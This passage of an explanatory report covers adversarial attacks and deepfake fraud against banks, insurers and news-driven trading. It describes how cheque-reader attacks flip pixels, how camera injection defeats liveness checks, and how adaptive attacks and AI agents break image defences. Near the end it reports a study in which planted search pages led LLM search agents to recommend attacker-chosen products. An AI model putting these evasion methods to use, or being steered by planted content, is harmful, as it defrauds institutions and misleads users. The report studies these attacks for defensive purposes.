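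A real fraudster would find this much harder. Pintore and colleagues could inspect the models' internals and knew the exact question in advance, and they describe their results as an upper bound. They didn't test whether the altered invoices also mislead models that the attacker can't inspect. They made the models give stock replies such as "No Answer", although they expect the method to work for sums of money. A fraudster who wanted to change both the amount and the account number would need two false answers at once, and on Donut the success rate for two was close to zero. Both models are small, and neither read the unaltered invoices well.

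### Cheques deposited by phone

*Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) raised the possibility that misreading the handwritten amount on a cheque could cause a bank to withdraw the wrong sum. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Balkanski, Chase and colleagues attacked cheque-reading software that they had licensed from suppliers to major US banks.

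Cheque readers typically convert the picture to pure black and white, so an attacker can't make many slight changes of shade and can only flip pixels from one colour to the other. A stray black dot on white paper is easy to see, so the team flipped only pixels along the edges of the pen strokes, where the change looks like uneven ink. To choose them, it flipped a pixel, queried the software and checked how far the probability of the correct amount fell.

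Two separate models also check each other. One reads the amount in figures and the other reads it in words, and the system flags the cheque if they disagree. The attack has to push both to the same wrong amount. It first flips pixels until both models are less sure of the true amount $y$, and then selects a target:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{i \neq y}\ \min\left(F_C(x)_i,\ F_L(x)_i\right)$$

Here $x$ is the altered cheque, $F_C(x)_i$ is the figures model's probability for amount $i$, and $F_L(x)_i$ is the words model's probability for the same amount. Suppose the figures model gives 30% to $461 and 20% to $701, while the words model gives them 1% and 15%. The smaller probability is 1% for $461 and 15% for $701, so the attack selects $701 and flips more pixels to raise its probability in both models.

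The attack worked on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. In one case both models read a cheque for $401 as $701, each with at least 80% confidence. In successful attacks where both models were at least 50% confident, the attack flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide.

Those successes also took an average of about 10,400 queries per cheque, and the licensed software returned its confidence for every query. A customer's banking app is unlikely to show that confidence, and a bank would surely notice someone depositing the same cheque thousands of times. The attacker also can't freely choose the new amount, because it depends on which mistakes both models tend to make. The same method succeeded almost every time against simple models that read single handwritten digits, so requiring two readings to agree probably helped, but it did not stop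 the attack.

### Forged identity documents

Criminals can buy a picture of an identity document or use somebody else's. FS-ISAC's *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024) mentions an underground website that charged $15 for generated identity documents good enough to get past verification systems. At a security conference in 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated some current methods. According to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security*, less than $300 buys a stolen Social Security number, a background report, a suitable printer and an AI face generator, which are enough to open an account with a real name and a fake face in under five minutes. The demonstration doesn't show how often criminals succeed.

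Some checks ask the customer to hold the document up during a live video call, so that its security features catch the light. In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly built a lighting rig to imitate those features on forged documents. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which carry legal weight as electronic signatures. His face-swapping software failed briefly, exposing his real face on camera.

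### Face checks at account opening

To open an account on a phone, a customer usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Stricter systems also run a liveness test, which looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the customer to blink. Fraudsters try to pass these checks with deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI.

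LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *How Presentation and Injection Attacks Enable Deepfake Fraud* distinguishes two ways to deliver a fake to an identity check. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the fake to the camera, perhaps on a second screen or as a mask. The camera films it normally and may record clues such as glare or the edge of the screen. In a camera injection attack, the fraudster feeds the software a false video stream in place of the camera's footage. With no screen to reflect light, the software receives a clean video that seems to come from the phone's own camera.

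The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Criminals obtain a stolen or generated identity document, make a face-swapped video to match it, and inject that video into the live check. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) explains that other software can imitate the phone itself. Some criminals skip the deepfake and inject genuine photos or videos stolen from the victim, which the system reads correctly but which are not live.

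Banks may not notice a successful injection until they see suspicious activity on the account, according to Biometric Update's *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition*. That makes the crime hard to count. *How Verifus is reshaping digital identity fraud*, by the fraud-detection vendor BioCatch, describes a criminal tool that has turned up in British account openings. The bank's app receives a recorded selfie video in which the supposed customer blinks on request and holds up a valid document. The security catalogue MITRE ATLAS also lists a face-swap injection, but SecurityBrief New Zealand describes that case as an exercise by the vendor iProov.

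A man opened more than 40 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO by submitting selfies that blended his own face with the faces on other people's identity documents. He got some of the documents by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking interested people for copies, and took others from social media. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that the fraud came to light when one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. On 17 June 2026 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026), which gives the number of accounts as 47 rather than 46.

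He also has to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is less than €300 per account, but it leaves out most of the harm because it doesn't include the losses of the people who were defrauded. Criminals telephoned them while posing as bank staff and used the accounts to collect their money.

*Deepfake Bank Fraud*, published by Brightside, which sells security training, notes that public reports don't establish whether the man uploaded his selfies or injected them. It also says that the bank's software had accepted the mismatched pair before a human reviewer caught it. A blended face like this is close to an adversarial example, since the software approved a match that a person rejected. But he used ordinary face-swapping tools, and nobody has reported pixel changes calculated to fool ABN AMRO's model.

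Police elsewhere have found similar schemes. In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had used 21 stolen identity cards in 44 applications for bank accounts, about 30 of which succeeded, according to iProov (2026). Incognia's *How deepfakes are actually getting past your defenses* describes a Brazilian group that used fake images of real customers to add new devices to their accounts. The group made more than 550 attempts and moved about $20 million through the accounts over four years. Both companies sell fraud prevention, but others can check the police cases they describe.

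Overall rates are less certain. The identity-checking company Entrust reported a 165% rise in deepfake detections in November 2026, according to CyberSec24. Entrust sells deepfake protection, and its detections can rise because criminals try more often, its detectors improve or it handles more checks.

In the largest thefts involving deepfakes, criminals deceived people and did not need an image model to approve anything. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram by using AI to impersonate people. FS-ISAC lists a $25 million transfer that followed a video meeting with a fake finance chief.

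### How much recorded fraud uses adversarial examples?

None of these court cases, police investigations or company figures includes a documented adversarial example. Where the method is known, the criminals used plain fakes, stolen documents or genuine recordings. The published totals don't separate the methods, so they don't show the exact share of each.

Fraudsters probably choose realistic fakes over adversarial images partly because fakes are easier to make. The attack on cheque readers needed thousands of queries and usually failed, whereas ICAEW points out that free tools produce a convincing receipt in seconds. Realistic fakes can also fool people. If an insurer's software sends a suspicious claim to a human adjuster, the adjuster will see only a scratch in an adversarial picture of one and reject the claim, but a realistic picture of a crushed bumper may convince the adjuster as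 well as the software.

The records could still be missing some cases. An insurer that paid too much for a scratch would probably blame a poor estimate, and few claims departments would think to test the photograph for calculated pixel changes. Fraudsters may also use such changes once firms screen pictures for signs of AI. FS-ISAC's classification of deepfake threats has a separate category for adversarial attacks on deepfake detectors, in which a criminal alters the pixels of a fake so that the detector passes it as genuine.

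## How well do defences against manipulated images work?

Adversarial examples and faked pictures need different defences. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing make a model harder to mislead but don't protect against fakes. Firms use image detectors, watermarks, signed records and liveness tests against fakes.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while it is still learning and teach it the right answer for each altered picture. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

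$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

As before, $x$ is a picture, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the parameters and $L$ the loss. The change to the picture is $\delta$, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that alter each pixel value by at most 8/255. The attacker solves the maximisation by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most. The developer then solves the minimisation by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over all pictures, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average.

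A training program takes a batch of pictures, alters each with several steps of projected gradient descent, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered versions. It then attacks the updated model again, because the old alterations no longer work as well. Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so the program trains the model on the worst one the attack finds. The resulting model resists known attacks, but there is no proof that it resists all possible attacks.

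Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% by adding a step to a network that had already gone through adversarial training. When a value inside the network differs only slightly from its usual average, the step replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists their model as the most robust on this test. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the same method reached 62.12% against attacks that were allowed half as much change.

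All these records come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A better attack could only lower them.

The protection makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures, and Bunzel calculated the loss for 186 robust models. The 30 ImageNet models scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower than the same kinds of network after normal training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was about 14 points where Bunzel could compare identical designs. The record holder on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%.

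If a defence lowered an insurer's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, the insurer would misread 8,500 more of every 100,000 honest claims to resist an attack that no court case or company figure has yet documented. Grading dents differs from telling 1,000 kinds of object apart, so the real loss could be much smaller, but a firm should measure it before adopting the defence.

Training also takes more computation, about nine times as much per step with a typical ten-step attack, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that, with the methods of the time, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take 25,000 top-end chips about 3,000 years. People also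 scored only about 90% in a small test, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels, so a perfect score on this benchmark is the wrong goal. *MeanSparse* has since raised accuracy slightly without more training, so better methods may bring improvements that extra computing power can't.

A model trained this way is trained only on the changes in $S$. The attack by Jia and colleagues on commercial models changed pixel values by up to 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 limit and four times the ImageNet limit. A printed patch or a line of text in the picture is also outside $S$.

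### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does come with a proof. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the model classify every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the model gives the leading answer on a noisy copy with probability $p$, then no change smaller than the certified radius $R$ can alter the majority answer, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved:

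$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 \approx 0.32$.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path, 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. If the attacker moves the picture by less than that, more than half of the cloud stays on the correct side and the majority answer does not change. With a boundary of any other shape, the attacker must move the picture at least as far to change the majority answer, so the proof works for any network.

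The radius measures the change to the whole picture. To calculate the size of a change, one squares the change in each pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A radius of 0.32 allows an attacker to change one value by about 80 of the 255 steps, or about 6,700 values by one step each. The gradient attack in the earlier worked example changed all 150,528 values by two steps each, which has a size of 3.04, more than nine times the radius. The proof does not show whether the answer holds for changes larger than the radius.

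Most printed patches far exceed the radius, as does cropping or rotating the picture. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same under small changes, so a wrong answer can be certified too, and a generated picture of a crushed bumper would get a certificate for "crushed bumper".

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet. In the table, a picture counts as certified only if the answer is correct and the proof covers the stated radius.

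| Noise level σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Later methods have improved on these figures, but the radius is still limited because software can only estimate $p$ by sampling. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the largest achievable radius at about $4\sigma$. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. Checking one photograph of a dent this way also requires running the model 100,000 times.

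### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

Researchers have proposed many defences that need fewer resources. Some put a second classifier in front of the model to reject suspicious pictures, and others try to clean the picture first. Most of these defences later failed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

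A defence often stops existing attacks only because they weren't designed to get around it. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. Suppose an insurer rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before passing a picture to its model. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the standard attack can't use it to work out how to change the picture. But the model is no better at recognising dents than before. An adaptive attacker ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient, then checks whether the resulting picture still misleads the full system.

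*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presented three techniques for attacking defences that hide or scramble the gradient. The techniques got around seven of nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. An attacker can also attack a detector placed in front of the model in a similar way, by adding the detector's score to the loss and searching for a picture that misleads both the detector and the model.

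Hiding the gradient gives even less protection against a transfer attack, since the attacker takes the gradient from another model anyway.

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, but AI agents can now do part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, gave agents the description and code of 51 published defence implementations and asked for images that got past them. The best agent succeeded against 21%. In the later conference version, several agents together broke 37%, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%. Current models would probably do better, since those are well over a year old. A firm that buys a defence should therefore ask who has tried to break it, and whether the attackers knew how it worked.

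### Image detectors

An AI-image detector is a classifier trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. Many rely on faint patterns that generators leave in a picture's fine texture, but resizing and compression can destroy these patterns, and each new generator leaves different ones.

In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 33 generators that weren't used to train their own detector, FOX. FOX builds on a general vision model, which is changed only slightly during training so that the detector doesn't memorise the quirks of particular generators. The table compares FOX with B-Free, one of the strongest existing detectors, on some of the generators. Both use a fixed cut-off, and random guessing would score 50%.

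| Generator | B-Free | FOX |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| Midjourney v7 | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 72.1% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| Firefly | 98.6% | 58.7% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 51.2% | 53.8% |

FOX averaged about 90% over all 33, despite two near-failures. Newness alone doesn't explain them, because B-Free handled Firefly easily. The detector DeFake had a much lower average, 76.5%, but scored 78.4% on FLUX.2 Klein, where both stronger detectors were close to guessing. A firm that combines several detectors may therefore catch more fakes but also get more false alarms.

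The Firefly result depends partly on the cut-off. Given one Firefly picture and one real one, FOX rates the Firefly picture as more likely to be fake about 90% of the time, so a different cut-off would have worked much better. To find that cut-off, a firm needs labelled examples from the generator that fraudsters are using. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares this to malware detection, where new families of malware appear after the classifier is already in use.

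Recent work suggests the problem may be solvable. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), most earlier detectors scored 46% to 75% on pictures whose content and processing differed from the training data. The new method scored 95% to 98% after training on a single generator. The paper's tests differ from those of Giakoumoglou and colleagues, so it's unclear how well the method would do on FLUX.2 Klein.

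Insurance fraud may be harder to detect than the pictures in these tests, which were mostly wholly generated, because a claimant can start with a genuine photograph and make the scratch look worse. FOX gives one verdict for the whole picture and can't point to the altered part. It also wrongly flagged real photographs of a cyclist blurred by motion and a chef in dark, grainy conditions. A driver who photographs a dent at night may well send a similar picture. FOX can add a written explanation, but a separate model writes it after it is given the verdict. An insurer that quoted this explanation in a refusal letter would be giving the customer a plausible reason that may not be the true one.

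### What happens when fakes are rare?

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if most pictures are genuine. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, 100 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 fakes and 5% of the 9,900 genuine photographs, which is 495. Of the 585 flagged pictures, only 90 are fake:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

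If the insurer rejected every flagged claim, it would wrong 495 honest customers to stop 90 dishonest ones, and ten fakes would still get through. If a new generator cut the share of fakes caught to 60%, only 11% of flagged pictures would be fake. The false positive rate has a larger effect on this share. If it fell to 0.5% and the detector still caught 90 fakes, about 140 pictures would be flagged and 65% of them would be fake. A buyer should ask for the false positive rate on ordinary customer photographs before asking how many fakes a detector catches.

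Flagging images can still be worthwhile when only 15% of those flagged are fake, if a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. If a check costs £10 and each fake would have earned £800 (both figures invented), the insurer spends £5,850 and saves up to £72,000. The person checking needs evidence besides the picture, since a realistic fake can fool people too.

### Watermarks and signed records

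The maker of a generator can also mark its pictures on purpose, so that detection doesn't depend on accidental traces. Google's SynthID is a well-known example of such a watermark. In a simple design, the generator has a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each pixel value, and raises or lowers each value by one step to match. The detector multiplies the picture's values by the pattern and adds up the results. Because the original picture is unrelated to the pattern, its contribution mostly cancels out, while the tiny changes add up, as they do in an adversarial example. For a picture with 150,528 values that vary by about 50 steps around their average, the mark adds 150,528 to the sum, and the picture adds or subtracts a random amount, typically about 19,400. The detector can therefore pick out the mark clearly, even though people can't see it.

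A fraudster can avoid a watermark by using a generator that doesn't add one, such as an open model on a private computer. They can also damage a watermark by adding noise to the picture and having another model repaint the fine detail. An insurer can therefore conclude almost nothing from a missing watermark. Finding one is good evidence that the picture came from a particular generator, but it doesn't prove fraud, because an honest customer may have used an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph.

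Signed provenance documents where a picture came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how the picture was made, together with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature against the signer's public certificate. If someone has changed the picture since it was signed, the hash no longer matches.

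The signature is very hard to forge without the key, but it's easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include the signed record, and many websites and messaging services remove the record when they process a picture. As long as most honest customers send unsigned pictures, an insurer can't treat a missing record as suspicious. A valid record can also accompany a misleading picture. If a fraudster uses a signing camera to photograph a screen that shows a crushed bumper, the record is valid because the camera did take the photograph.

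### Liveness tests and injected video

Banks have an advantage over insurers because they can test a customer's face live. The bank's app may ask for a random head movement, which a recording is unlikely to contain. It may also flash colours on the phone's screen and check that the face reflects them in the right order. Live face-swapping software can follow the head movement, and good software may also imitate the reflections.

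To catch camera injection, the app also has to check the phone. It can look for virtual-camera software and signs of tampering, or compare the movement in the video with readings from the phone's motion sensors. A criminal who controls the phone can try to falsify those signals.

Separate standards cover the two routes. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, uses two error rates: the share of attacks of each type that the system accepts as genuine, and the share of genuine customers that it rejects as attacks. A system can do well on this test and still accept injected video, because the standard covers only fakes held up to the camera. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, from 2024, covers injection. Testers combine different injection methods, such as a virtual camera, with different injected content, such as a face-swapped recording.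 The International Organization for Standardization has been working on a counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456.

A certificate records how a system performed against the attacks a laboratory tried. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, somebody who makes 38 attempts, the number Spanish police attributed to one suspect, has a 32% chance of succeeding at least once. A bank can reduce this risk by limiting retries and linking attempts from the same phone.

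### Changing the odds outside the model

An insurer can make fraud harder without improving its model. Its app can open the camera itself, refuse uploads from the photo library and ask for a second picture from a random angle, so that a fraudster can't just edit a file. Staging the damage, photographing a screen or injecting video would still be possible, but each takes more work. A limit of three retakes would also block attacks that use the model's answers to refine an image, such as the one on cheque readers, which took 10,400 queries. It wouldn't stop an attack prepared entirely on another model.

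A second source helps most if the claimant doesn't control it. A garage can inspect the car, and the insurer can compare the claim with photographs from the start of the policy or with the other driver's account. If such a check were as accurate as the detector in the example and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 fakes and about 25 genuine photographs among the 585 already flagged. The share of fakes among the flagged photographs would rise from 15% to roughly three-quarters. A second image detector would probably help less, because it might well misjudge the same blurred or grainy photographs as the first.

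Inspecting every car with a claim above a set amount caps the loss from each fake, however badly it misleads the model. Fraudsters can respond by claiming just below the limit, so the insurer should also inspect some small claims at random. If it inspects 5% of them, a single fake claim will probably escape inspection, but someone who files 20 has a 64% chance of facing at least one. The insurer can also pay the garage for the repair instead of sending cash to the claimant, which removes most of the profit from an invented dent unless the garage is part of the fraud.

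## How does false news reach markets and company data?

A program that trades on news may have only seconds to check a report before the price moves, whereas an insurer can delay a payment until a garage has inspected the car. The program has to rely on the text and the publisher's name, and an outsider can fake either.

### From headline to order

Suppose a fictional company, Harrow Foods, cuts its profit forecast and a news agency reports it. A typical trading program receives the headline with a time stamp and a code for the publisher. It matches names in the text against a list of companies and replaces "Harrow Foods" with the company's stock ticker. This can go wrong when a name has another meaning, as with Apple or Delta. If a headline about a war or a tax doesn't name a company, the program links it to an industry or a whole stock index.

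The program also turns the wording into a number. Older programs count words from a list of good and bad ones. With $P$ good words and $N$ bad ones, a common score is

$$s = \frac{P - N}{P + N},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Counting is fast but crude. The phrase "cuts losses" contains two bad words, yet it is good news. A language model reads the whole sentence and handles such phrases much better, though it takes longer.

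The program then multiplies the score by three weights, which reflect how closely the story concerns the company, how new it is and how reliable the publisher has been. If the Harrow headline scores −0.8 and the weights are 1, 1 and 0.9, the signal is −0.72. A rule such as "sell 2,000 shares if the signal is below −0.5" turns this into an order. Real systems differ in detail, and many combine the signal with other data.

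None of these steps verifies that Harrow cut its forecast. The closest thing to a check is the weight given to the publisher, so an attacker using information injection gains most by publishing a false story under a trusted publisher's name.

Other programs trade on price movements and read no news. They can still spread the effect of a false story, because the first trades based on it move the price.

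### The hijacked Associated Press account, 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, and posted a false report of an attack on the White House. They had first sent phishing messages to AP's corporate network, according to eWeek's *AP News Service Hacked, Fake Tweet Says White House Attacked*. A group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility.

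ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that the tweet appeared at 1:07 p.m. New York time. AP denied it at 1:12 (Associated Press, 2013). Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes, by which time users had shared the tweet about 4,000 times.

Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* cites Reuters data showing that a three-minute plunge after the false post wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The Dow Jones index fell 0.98%, and both indexes recovered. Oil prices and government bond yields also dipped, although the post had mentioned neither.

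Investors did not actually lose $136.5 billion, because that total values every share at the latest price, and only a small fraction of shares change hands in three minutes. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) used a similar but rougher method to estimate $180 billion, starting from the $18 trillion value of all listed American companies. People who sold near the bottom lost money to those who bought from them, while investors who did nothing ended up about where they had started.

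The same article blamed "hair-trigger trading algorithms". That is plausible, since a news-reading program would give a high weight to a publisher like AP. The speed alone doesn't prove it, because a human trader can also read a post and sell within three minutes.

### The false Pentagon picture, 2023

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media shortly after the stock market opened at 9:30 a.m. Just past 10:00, the S&P 500 was down about 0.3%, its lowest point of the session so far. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) described this as possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. Kertscher, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30 and that the building in the picture was not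 the Pentagon.

Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* reports that gold and government bonds briefly rose, as they usually do when investors are frightened. Snopes cites a stock market fall of 0.26% four minutes after a prominent account posted the claim, but says only that the picture may have caused it. A move of that size can easily happen on an ordinary morning.

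The case also does not show that a model misread an image. Social media accounts and websites popular with day traders repeated the claim in words, so a program could have reacted to the text alone.

### The false tariff headline, 2025

The largest of these swings came on 7 April 2025, after President Trump's new tariffs had pushed prices down for several days. Czopek (2025) reconstructed the events of that morning for PolitiFact in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*.

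| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 | A Fox News presenter asks Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, about a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett answers that the president will decide. |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb. |
| 10:11 | An X account with nearly 700 followers posts that, according to Hassett, Trump is considering a pause for every country except China. |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the same claim. |
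| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear. At about this time, presenters on the business channel CNBC repeat the claim on air. |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House has called the claim fake news. |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it too. |

Reuters also published the false claim that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause, crediting CNBC, and later withdrew the story. Jones (2025), in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'*, puts the brief gain in market value at an estimated $2.4 trillion. The Dow went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then back to a loss of 629. The S&P 500 rose over 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain, according to Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*.

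Prices were already rising two minutes before the earliest post that Czopek found, so neither X account can have started the rise, although Roberts, writing the same day, traced the episode to the Walter Bloomberg post. The smaller account later said it had repeated a headline that trading desks had been sending round since 10:09. Nobody has publicly identified where that headline came from.

People passed the claim on at every step that Czopek could trace. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the Wall Street Journal that they had seen the headline at 10:09 and then found another account's post from 10:12. They decided the headline must be credible because the market was moving, but the rumour may well have caused that rise. Presenters at CNBC and journalists at Reuters then gave the claim the authority of established news outlets. Programs may have done much of the buying, and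 one could have produced the original headline, but the published record doesn't establish either.

The episode also makes filtering for reputable publishers look less safe, because a program that ignored X and read only Reuters could still have received the false claim. Checking whether the claim was plausible would not have helped much either, since two days later Trump did announce a 90-day delay for most countries, but not China.

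### False news written with AI

The clearest case of someone trading while publishing AI-written falsehoods is much smaller. In August 2026, the securities regulator in the Chinese province of Sichuan penalised a private investor over articles about soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), from the finance site 金融界, reports that the investor published four articles on 28 November 2023 claiming that a boiler failure had stopped a producer's factory for at least six months. Two days later, the investor published 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the factory. The investor had used an AI tool to write all 17 from online rumours.

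According to the posting times in Deep News' *Individual Born in 1997 Fined Nearly 500,000 Yuan for Using AI*, the second batch took 42 minutes, or about three and a half minutes per article. By the day after each batch, the articles had 8,794 reads in total. The investor traded soda ash futures during this period and made about 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,000). The regulator confiscated the profit and fined the investor another 400,000 yuan.

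The investor argued that the articles had no effect on the market and that the trades weren't based on them. The regulator rejected both arguments and treated everything earned from trading in that period as illegal gains. It didn't have to show that the articles had moved the price, and they may not have, since they were read fewer than 9,000 times. Nothing in the case suggests that a trading program read them.

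Other cases also involved easily produced text and small gains. In May 2026, Beijing's regulator fined two people 200,000 and 250,000 yuan for false articles about large new chip orders at a listed company. One had rewritten the other's article and blamed AI for the content. Their illegal gains were about 120 and 174 yuan. Police in Sichuan penalised a man who had used an AI model to write a 3,000-character article that invented changes to stock-market taxes and trading rules. 新华网's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026) says that he wanted income from web traffic, so he didn't need anyone to trade. In December 2025, Chinese regulators closed a batch of accounts for spreading false market information, according to Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025).

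A British fraudster tried to spread false news through a more trusted channel, a company's own public announcement. In November 2026, a London court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for a fake £154 million bid for Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's notice *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). He owned almost £70,000 of Touchstone's shares and hoped to double their value. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that he used ChatGPT for document templates and guidance, forged a bank letter and urged the company to announce the offer.

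Touchstone's chief executive thought the offer too good to be true, and the company never announced it. An announcement from the company would have influenced traders and their programs more than any post on social media. Fake bids have moved share prices before without AI. In 2015, Jones notes, Twitter's shares rose more than 8% after a false takeover story that imitated the format of Bloomberg News.

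### How bot networks fake agreement

Traders and programs often treat agreement between sources as evidence. If three sources each get a story wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time ($0.1^3$). But if one person controls all three, their agreement is no better evidence than a single report.

A bot network can skew programs that average the tone of posts about a company. One operator uses software to run many accounts, has a language model reword a claim for each, and makes the accounts share and answer each other's posts. Suppose a program scores 40 genuine posts about a company, all neutral, at an average of 0. If the network adds 60 fake posts that each score −1, the average falls to −0.6. Deleting exact copies wouldn't help, because each fake post is worded differently.

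The published accounts of the 2013, 2023 and 2025 incidents don't identify any such network. The closest measurements of faked agreement come from tests of AI assistants that search the web. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced the top search results with pages promoting a product or service the attacker had chosen, and counted the attack as a success when the model recommended it.

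A single page imitating an authoritative institution misled AI assistants in 14.2% of cases on average. Three pages posing as independent sources, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, succeeded in 24.8%. When the forum post cited a review and both cited the supposed authority, the rate rose to 37.2%. Adding different sources made the attack more effective, but repeating the same one did not. By contrast, a large number of posts can be enough to mislead a program that simply averages them.

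### Disinformation and bank withdrawals

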